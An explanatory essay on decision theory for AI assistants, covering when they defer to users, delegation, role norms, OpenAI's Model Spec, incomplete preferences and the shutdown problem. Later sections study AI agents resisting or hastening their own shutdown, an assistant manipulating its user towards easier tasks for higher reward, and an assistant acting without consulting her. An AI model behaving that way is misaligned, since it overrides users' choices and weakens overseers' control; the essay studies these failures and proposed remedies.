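The theory gives Rob no reason to avoid Alice's opinion, but it doesn't make him act on it. If her answers are wrong 2% of the time, he will book the hotel whatever she says, so hearing her answer before deciding is worth 40, the same as booking without asking.

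Neth agrees that Rob can reasonably ignore an answer that is probably mistaken if Rob's initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But deference was supposed to protect people from designers' errors about what they want. If Rob defers only when its initial beliefs leave enough room for doubt, designers have to get those beliefs right, which is presumably just as hard as getting people's preferences right. The larger loss in the pension example only partly solves this problem, because it gives the assistant a strong reason to ask only if the assistant knows how bad a mistake would be.

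An assistant might also refuse the information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes the expected result worse for someone who maximises expected utility and is certain to update her beliefs correctly. Neth doubts that real AI systems will meet these conditions, since exact updating is computationally intractable. An agent that thinks there is any chance it will update incorrectly will sometimes have reason to refuse free information.

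Agents that violate independence can also have reason to refuse it, including those with the risk attitudes Buchak defends. Suppose a user approves 30% of a certain kind of proposal, and her answer is right three-quarters of the time whether she approves or rejects. A good proposal is worth +10 to her and a bad one −10. If the assistant maximises expected utility, asking her and doing what she says is worth

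0.3 × (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10) = 1.5

Doing nothing is worth 0, and acting without asking is worth −2, so it asks. Now suppose the assistant copies a cautious user and squares the probability of doing better. If it defers, there is a 7.5% chance of −10, a 70% chance of 0 and a 22.5% chance of +10, which it values at

−10 + 0.925² × 10 + 0.225² × 10 ≈ −0.9

This assistant does nothing and never asks its user, because matching her attitude to risk removes its reason to consult her. A designer could forbid such attitudes, but Neth considers that a significant drawback, since many people might want their assistants to share their caution.

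### When should she hand over the decision?

The user also has to decide whether to defer to the assistant. If she errs 20% of the time, deciding for herself about proposals like the pension is worth 7 to her on average, and letting the assistant decide is worth 8. She would gain by delegating even if the assistant charged a fee worth 0.5.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that a person deciding whether to delegate to an AI should weigh how closely its aims match her own against how accurate its beliefs are and what it can do. They point out that people already delegate to financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay.

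A user needs extraordinary trust in an AI to delegate every possible decision to it. Even if the AI shares her aims, whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must expect the same. If its aims might differ from hers, she must also be confident that it would rank actions as she would if she knew its beliefs and aims. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people can rarely justify such broad delegation.

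Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and is offered a bet that pays 50 cents if it rains and costs her 50 cents if it doesn't. The AI will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She knows these forecasts are too timid, because it always rains when the AI says 60% and never when it says 40%. If the AI decides for her, it will take the bet only when it is going to rain, so she gains 25 cents on average. If she decides without its forecast, she can expect to gain nothing. She can therefore delegate this bet without accepting the AI's probabilities, and Herrmann and colleagues show that she never loses by delegating such a bet, whatever the odds.

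An AI's abilities can also change which decisions arise. An assistant that can negotiate automatically may enter high-stakes negotiations that its user never would have. The user might prefer its judgement on any given problem and still be worse off, if delegating exposes her to worse problems.

Herrmann and colleagues assume that the principal and the AI both maximise expected utility. They acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice, and offer their results as a benchmark. No utility function for money can measure what the user with the two gambles would gain by delegating both decisions. The framework also relies on the principal's beliefs about the AI, which may be as poor as those of Ellis and Huang's participants.

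### The norms of a role

A designer could give the assistant the standards that people expect of anyone doing its job, and so avoid estimating how often each user errs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preference matching with such standards. The standards for an AI system with a narrow task would come from that task, while a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

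The holidaymaker would pay $50 for each of three changes that take her from Bangkok back to Bangkok. Before the third payment, a good travel agent would warn her that she was about to end up where she started, $150 poorer. If she still wanted the change, the agent would make it. An assistant can do the same without deciding whether cyclic preferences are irrational. But standards differ between roles, and someone managing a trust fund for her might have a duty to refuse the third payment.

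One objection is that somebody has to choose the norms, and people disagree about them. An agency that earns $50 per change would want the assistant to book the change immediately, while a consumer group might want it to refuse. If the designer settles this by adding up everyone's preferences, the assistant is again aiming to satisfy preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on the standards. This is a contractualist answer, which justifies rules by whether the people affected could agree to them. People with different values don't need to agree on what is good overall, only on how a particular system should behave, and different systems can have different rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that current training methods confuse judging whether an answer meets a standard with saying which answer one prefers overall. A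 rater might prefer a flattering answer but agree that a good adviser wouldn't give it.

This reply works best for rules that most people would accept anyway. A rule that the assistant should warn the user and then obey her seems likely to get broad support, given the restraint Bartling's participants showed. It is less clear what people would agree on when an informed user wants something others consider foolish, since a patient person and an impatient one may each reject the other's rule. In practice, developers write most of the rules, although OpenAI says it has changed some of its own in response to public input.

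### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public set of rules that the company trains its models to follow. The October 2025 version gives instructions five levels of authority. From highest to lowest, they are OpenAI's fixed rules, OpenAI's system-level instructions, instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, the user's instructions, and default guidelines, which context alone is enough to override. When instructions conflict, the higher level wins, and at the same level the later instruction wins. The assistant should normally ignore an instruction that it suspects is mistaken.

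Within these limits, OpenAI wants the assistant to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. The company places as many rules as it can at the lowest level, partly to avoid paternalism. If an action depends on an assumption about what the user wants, the assistant should ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It should also give her the information she needs to make her own decision. OpenAI acknowledged in the same version that its models didn't yet fully follow these rules.

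According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a rule in September 2025 that an assistant may act only within limits its user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly, on its actions, intermediate goals and costs. OpenAI compared the assistant to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work, and also told it to prefer reversible actions. Under this rule, the assistant shouldn't enrol the investor in the pension without her agreement, even though the calculation gives 8 for acting and 7 for asking. Neth worries about the assistant's estimate of its user's competence, but the rule doesn't depend on that estimate.

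Concern for users' wellbeing limits deference in other cases. In October 2025 OpenAI expanded its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. Under this guidance, the assistant should acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. OpenAI also added a fixed rule that the assistant should support people's connections to the wider world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself. This rule applies even if a lonely user says she prefers the assistant to her friends.

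An update in August 2026 clarified how the assistant should respond to false or unsupported premises, such as the investor's belief that her employer had asked for 30%. The release notes list no change to the order of authority.

Anthropic's written principles for Claude are known as its constitution. According to Ellis and Huang, they put a user's stated goals first.

### A user who knows that her choices conflict

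Suppose the user with the two gambles has read the arguments on both sides and understands that her choices violate independence. She tells the assistant to take the certain $3,000 whenever she faces the first decision, and to try for the $4,000 whenever she faces the second.

Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should do both. Only her money is at risk, and she knows what she is doing, so the assistant has little reason to suspect her instruction is mistaken. If Ellis and Huang's description of Anthropic's principles is right, Claude should do the same, because she has stated what she wants.

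Neither approach settles what the assistant should do with a gamble she hasn't mentioned. Suppose she is offered a choice between a 50% chance of $3,000 and a 40% chance of $4,000, and the offer expires before the assistant can reach her. Her first instruction suggests taking the more likely prize, and her second suggests taking the larger one. The function fitted earlier to her attitude to risk doesn't help either, because both options have a value of exactly 1,000 under it. If the assistant does nothing, she loses the chance of a prize, so it has to guess.

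She might also tell the assistant to keep her choices consistent. Many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants likewise kept both a rule and the choices that broke it. If she asks for consistency on Monday and for both gambles on Tuesday, the later instruction takes priority under OpenAI's rules, so she gets both gambles. If she puts both requests in one message, the same principle might give priority to whichever she typed second. But the order is a poor guide to which request matters more to her, so it would be better to ask her.

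Following the latest instruction also makes it harder for a user to commit herself to a choice in advance. The present-biased user might tell the assistant today to wait for $110 on day 31, even if she asks for $100 on day 30. When she does ask, her new instruction replaces the old one and she gets the $100. The assistant could treat her earlier message as what she really intends, but then it would be deciding for her which instruction to obey. Under OpenAI's order of authority, developers' instructions outrank users', so she could instead put her money in a savings app whose developer has told the assistant to refuse early withdrawals. She would then be relying on the developer to have chosen a rule that suits her.

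## Can an assistant leave its user's preferences incomplete?

When a user hasn't ranked two options, an assistant could leave them unranked instead of inventing a preference for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think designers should consider this, partly out of worry that assistants could steer people into particular careers. An assistant that already ranks one career highest may push its user towards that career before she has decided what she wants.

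Suppose the user with job offers in Leeds and Lisbon could look after her elderly mother if she took the Leeds job, but the Lisbon job is the research post she has wanted for years. She has thought hard about both and prefers neither to the other.

### Unranked but not equal

Philosophers call two options incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the usual test for this, the small-improvement test. If the Leeds employer adds $1,000 to the salary and she still prefers neither job, the two weren't equally good, since the raise would have broken a tie.

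The test can mislead when someone can't detect small differences. The coffee drinker who can't taste the difference a single lump of sugar makes passes it, even though she cares only about taste. A larger improvement helps to distinguish this problem from incomplete preferences. If the Leeds user had a single scale of value and couldn't detect differences below some fixed size, two noticeable raises in a row would have to settle her choice. So if she notices each $1,000 raise and still can't choose after $2,000, a failure to detect small differences doesn't explain her indecision.

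She might also be undecided because she doesn't know enough about the jobs. Wang argues that more information wouldn't always help, using Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if the student had known exactly what he could contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, he might have found neither option better. A minority of philosophers think such choices always have an answer that the person can't see. If they are right, a well-informed assistant could look for that answer, but on Wang's view there is none to find until the user forms a preference.

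### What forced comparisons do to her

Developers usually ask people to pick one of two options and don't let them say that they can't choose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyse what an assistant learns from such answers. In their model, a person may have several utilities that she doesn't combine in any fixed way. Suppose the Leeds user has one utility for family and another for work.

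| Job | Family | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 8 | 4 |
| Leeds with $1,000 more | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Lisbon | 4 | 8 |

If she is forced to choose, she gives family a weight w and work a weight 1 − w, and adds up the results. The weight changes from one occasion to the next. Let it average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She then picks Leeds over Lisbon whenever w is above 0.5, which is half the time. With the raise, she picks Leeds whenever w is above 0.4875, or about 55% of the time. But she always picks the improved Leeds job over the original, because it is better at any weight.

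The noisy-choice model can't fit all three results. If Leeds and Lisbon have equal scores and she chooses the improved Leeds job over Lisbon 55% of the time, the model predicts that she will also choose it over the original Leeds job only 55% of the time. But she never turns down the raise, so the model understates how much it matters to her.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that, when the weight varies only a little, a fully rational person who chooses this way looks like someone with a single utility who makes mistakes. She seems to make more mistakes when each option is better in some respects and worse in others. An assistant that is certain what its user wants gains nothing by deferring to someone who makes mistakes, so forced questions can give it a reason not to consult a competent user.

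Their remedy is to let her say she can't compare the options, and to represent each option by a vector of utilities, such as (8, 4) for Leeds. One option then beats another only if it is better in at least one respect and worse in none. In a simulation, their method recovered the shape of two hidden utilities from 100 choices in which the chooser could keep more than one option. They also prove that, with vectors, deferring to a rational person is never a dominated strategy.

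That guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the user already works in Leeds, and the assistant knows both of her utilities. If it asks her about Lisbon, she stays where she is, because Benavoli and colleagues assume that people keep what they have unless the alternative is better. This gives (8, 4). If the assistant accepts the Lisbon job for her without asking, she gets (4, 8). Neither result dominates the other, so the assistant could move her to Portugal without violating the dominance rule. Benavoli and colleagues say that an assistant facing incomparable actions does nothing. That is sensible, but it is an additional rule that doesn't follow from comparing the vectors.

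People can also hesitate for opposite reasons. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish conflict, which someone might feel when choosing between saving her mother and saving a thousand strangers, from indifference, which she might feel when choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. In their simulations, people who were forced to answer sometimes resolved their indecision in ways the learning system didn't account for, such as choosing at random. This made the system much less accurate on some measures and slightly less on others. When people could report indecision, the system needed considerably fewer questions, even if one answer covered both conflict and indifference.

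Flanigan and Si identify another kind of priority that single comparisons can miss. Suppose a user wants to divide her weekends equally between her divorced parents. Which parent she should visit this weekend depends on which one she visits on other weekends. An assistant that asks only "your mother or your father?" may see her answers alternate and conclude that she is inconsistent, even though she has followed the same rule of equal division throughout.

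### Why an optimiser doesn't find choices hard

Wang argues that current AI agents can't recognise incommensurable options because their designers build them to optimise. The most common method scores each option on every objective, weights the scores and adds them up. The software that plans a self-driving car's path does this for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the results are ethically correct.

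With equal weights, the Leeds and Lisbon jobs both score 6. If Leeds pays $1,000 more, it scores 6.1 and the assistant recommends it, even though the raise doesn't settle the choice for the user.

The other common method, Pareto optimisation, lists every option that no other option dominates. It errs in the opposite direction, because it can leave a choice open when the user clearly prefers one option. If each $1,000 adds 0.1 to both utilities, a $30,000 raise brings the Leeds job to (11, 7), but Lisbon at (4, 8) stays on the list because it is still slightly better for her work. She may clearly prefer Leeds by then. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, which Pareto optimisation also leaves open. Both jobs would also stay on the list if she thought them exactly equal, so the list doesn't identify hard choices.

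A language model can write that a choice is hard, but Wang argues that it is only playing the part of a decision-maker by predicting text. Measuring the uncertainty in its next-word predictions doesn't help either, because ties and missing information also cause uncertainty. Wang's objection is stronger against a system that makes its own decisions than against an assistant, which only needs to recognise that its user finds the choice hard. Wang accepts that a model could in theory learn to predict this, but doubts that developers could collect suitable data.

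Wang gives three reasons why the failure matters. First, many values have no exact exchange rate. Experts could all be certain that no single weighting of fairness and efficiency is correct, but an optimiser would still need one. Second, choice data become unreliable. If the user takes the Lisbon job, she may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or deliberated until she came to prefer it, and the record looks the same in each case. Third, relying on the norms of a role doesn't avoid the problem, because those norms can also conflict.

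The last reason concerns trust. If Sartre's student had found his choice easy, we would suspect something was wrong with him, and we may feel the same about an agent that never treats a choice as hard. On its own, this is the weakest of the three reasons, because it appeals to a feeling that people don't have about most machines. Wang concedes that people have been content to use ordinary software even though it has never recognised hard choices. But AI agents handle a wider range of decisions with less supervision. A user who sees her assistant present a $1,000 raise as decisive has a concrete reason to doubt its advice about her career.

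### Asking several judges

Wang suggests building an assistant from several scoring rules with slightly different weights and letting it form a preference only when all the rules agree. This follows a proposal by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a jury whose members each hold a permissible ranking. Three such rules would score the jobs as follows.

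| Weight on family | Leeds | Leeds with $1,000 more | Leeds with $9,000 more | Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 5.6 |

The rules still give different answers after a $1,000 raise, so this assistant passes the small-improvement test. Every rule favours Leeds once the raise exceeds $8,000, so the assistant, unlike one that uses Pareto optimisation, doesn't treat every trade-off as a hard choice.

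The designer no longer decides between two jobs that are close, but still has to choose the range of weights. That range determines how close the jobs must be for the assistant to leave the choice open. If the weights ran only from 0.45 to 0.55, a raise of just over $4,000 would be enough to settle the choice. Wang expects the method to be slower and more expensive than a single scoring rule, and hasn't tested whether it works in practice.

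### Complete rankings within a task

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want a different kind of gap in the assistant's preferences. The assistant would rank all the options within a task but would not rank options from different tasks against each other. They call this local completeness.

The obvious alternative is to make the reward depend on what the user has asked for. Suppose she asks for help with her tax return, and the assistant receives the following rewards.

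| Task | Done well | Done badly |
|---|---|---|
| Tax return | 5 | 2 |
| Playlist | 9 | 3 |

Whichever task she sets, the assistant earns more by doing it well. But because the reward also changes with the context, an assistant that maximises its total reward has an incentive to change the context, here by influencing which task she sets. If it could persuade her to forget the tax return and ask for a playlist, it would earn 9 instead of 5, so it would do this even if it lost 3 points by persuading her.

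A designer could try to remove the incentive by making a good playlist worth 5 as well, but would then have to rebalance the rewards whenever the assistant's expectations changed. For example, if this year's tax return is so complicated that the assistant expects a reward of only 3 from it, the playlist will again offer the higher expected reward.

Under local completeness, the assistant groups possible futures by their schedule of tasks, meaning which task is in force at each time. It ranks futures that share a schedule but has no preference between futures with different schedules. For example, it prefers a good tax return to a bad one and a good playlist to a bad one, but it doesn't rank the tax return against the playlist. Raising the playlist's value from 9 to 10 doesn't change this, just as adding $1,000 to the Leeds job made no difference. Because the assistant doesn't rank one task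 against another, it has nothing to gain by steering her towards easier requests.

An assistant with these gaps in its preferences has no reason to avoid steering its user either. If it settled every gap with a coin toss, it might talk her out of doing her tax return half the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that such an assistant would have no reliable tendency to favour some contexts over others. To protect the user, a designer would have to add a rule, such as leaving the schedule to her.

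Leaving preferences incomplete has a drawback too. If the user asks for a playlist an hour before the tax deadline, a good human assistant would mention the tax return. An assistant with no preference between the two schedules has no reason to mention it, unless its designer has counted timely reminders as part of doing any task well.

### Being switched off

Switching an assistant off is an extreme change of task, because afterwards it can't earn any reward. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out Thornley's model of when an agent would resist this. The agent can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it plans by reasoning backwards from its later choices. He shows that an agent that prefers to stay on will then try to prevent the button from being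 pressed, and one that prefers to be off will try to get it pressed. An agent that distinguishes finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

As a solution, he proposes an agent that has preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. It would rather do two hours of good work than two hours of bad work, but it has no preference between stopping after two hours and stopping after five. So it has no reason to give anything up to delay or hasten its shutdown. Local completeness extends this idea from running times to schedules of tasks. The dispute over whether incomplete preferences can be exploited matters here because an agent that lost money through gaps in its preferences might come under pressure to complete them.

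Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar goal with a ranking that can be complete. They give obedience to a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so the assistant considers its tasks only when two actions are equally obedient. If obedience instead earned a bonus of 10 and each task were worth 4, three unfinished tasks would outweigh it. Absolute priority violates continuity, because no amount of useful work makes up for disobedience. They think such priorities suit shutdown because the instruction is clear, but would be harder to apply to vaguer rules. For example, a strict reading of "do not kill" might forbid a robot to drive.

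### When the assistant has to act

If the Lisbon offer expires tonight, an assistant that leaves the user's preferences incomplete still has to do something, and its choice may amount to ranking the jobs.

The assistant could ask her. This is clearly right for a career choice, but Wang points out that handing every hard choice to the driver would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car. If the assistant asks "Leeds or Lisbon?" and she picks Lisbon to end the conversation, recording her answer as a preference would complete her ranking without her noticing. The assistant should be able to record that she picked Lisbon without preferring it, and the question should let her answer that she can't decide.

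The assistant could also lay out the options and leave the choice to the user. This works with two jobs, but less well with many. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating organs, identified those that no other rule dominated, and left the choice among them to policymakers. A user who gets a long list will want the assistant to shorten or rank it, and doing either can amount to a recommendation.

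Tossing a coin is quick and favours neither job in the long run. Wang thinks this is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for a choice like the student's. A coin toss also makes it harder to hold anyone accountable, because the result doesn't reflect the reasons of whoever tossed it.

Defaults differ in whether they complete her preferences. An assistant that always chose Leeds in such cases would behave exactly as if she preferred Leeds. One that always kept her current job would leave her preferences incomplete. If she works in Leeds, it turns down Lisbon even with $1,000 more, and if she works in Lisbon, it turns down Leeds even with $1,000 more. No complete and transitive ranking of the jobs fits both decisions. To fit the first, it would have to rank Leeds at least as high as Lisbon with the extra $1,000, and so above Lisbon without it. To fit the second,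 it would have to rank Lisbon above Leeds for the same reason. However, this default favours whichever job she happened to take first.

Wang also considers letting the AI resolve the choice by deliberating until it forms a preference, as people sometimes do. The AI would have to revise its own objectives, and no current technology lets it do that as freely as people can. The revised objectives might also be dangerous or hard to interpret. Even if this worked, the user still wouldn't have a preference.

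Often the best action is to postpone the choice. The assistant could ask the Lisbon employer for another week if asking wouldn't put the offer at risk.

### Can developers train such preferences?

Standard training methods make it harder for an assistant to leave gaps in its user's preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that preference-based models usually give each person a complete ranking that doesn't depend on context, and developers use the same tools to train language models. A single score can represent a tie between Leeds and Lisbon, but any improvement to either option breaks the tie.

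Developers could start by letting raters call two options incomparable. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proposes a framework that learns a reward with several dimensions from such answers, then applies existing methods for multiple objectives to decide how to act. But many of those methods weight the dimensions and add them into a single score, so a system that uses one of them will still compare options that the rater called incomparable.

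Wang doubts that ordinary raters can distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones, or from options they know too little about. They may not need to make that distinction themselves. A rater who says she can't decide could be asked again with one option slightly improved. If she then chooses the improved option, the original two were probably close to equal. This adds questions, although Flanigan and Si's simulations suggest that recording indecision would mean fewer are needed elsewhere.

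Thornley and his co-authors have tried training the behaviour directly in simple agents in small grid worlds. Their method reduces an agent's reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random while still doing well within each run. In April 2026, Thornley, Carissa Cullen and others published a follow-up covering language models. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had thought it unclear how to engineer incomplete preferences at scale.

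Random choice alone doesn't prove that training has produced a gap, because an agent that valued short and long runs equally might also choose between them at random. Developers can use the small-improvement test, making the long runs slightly more rewarding and checking whether the agent still chooses the short ones as often.
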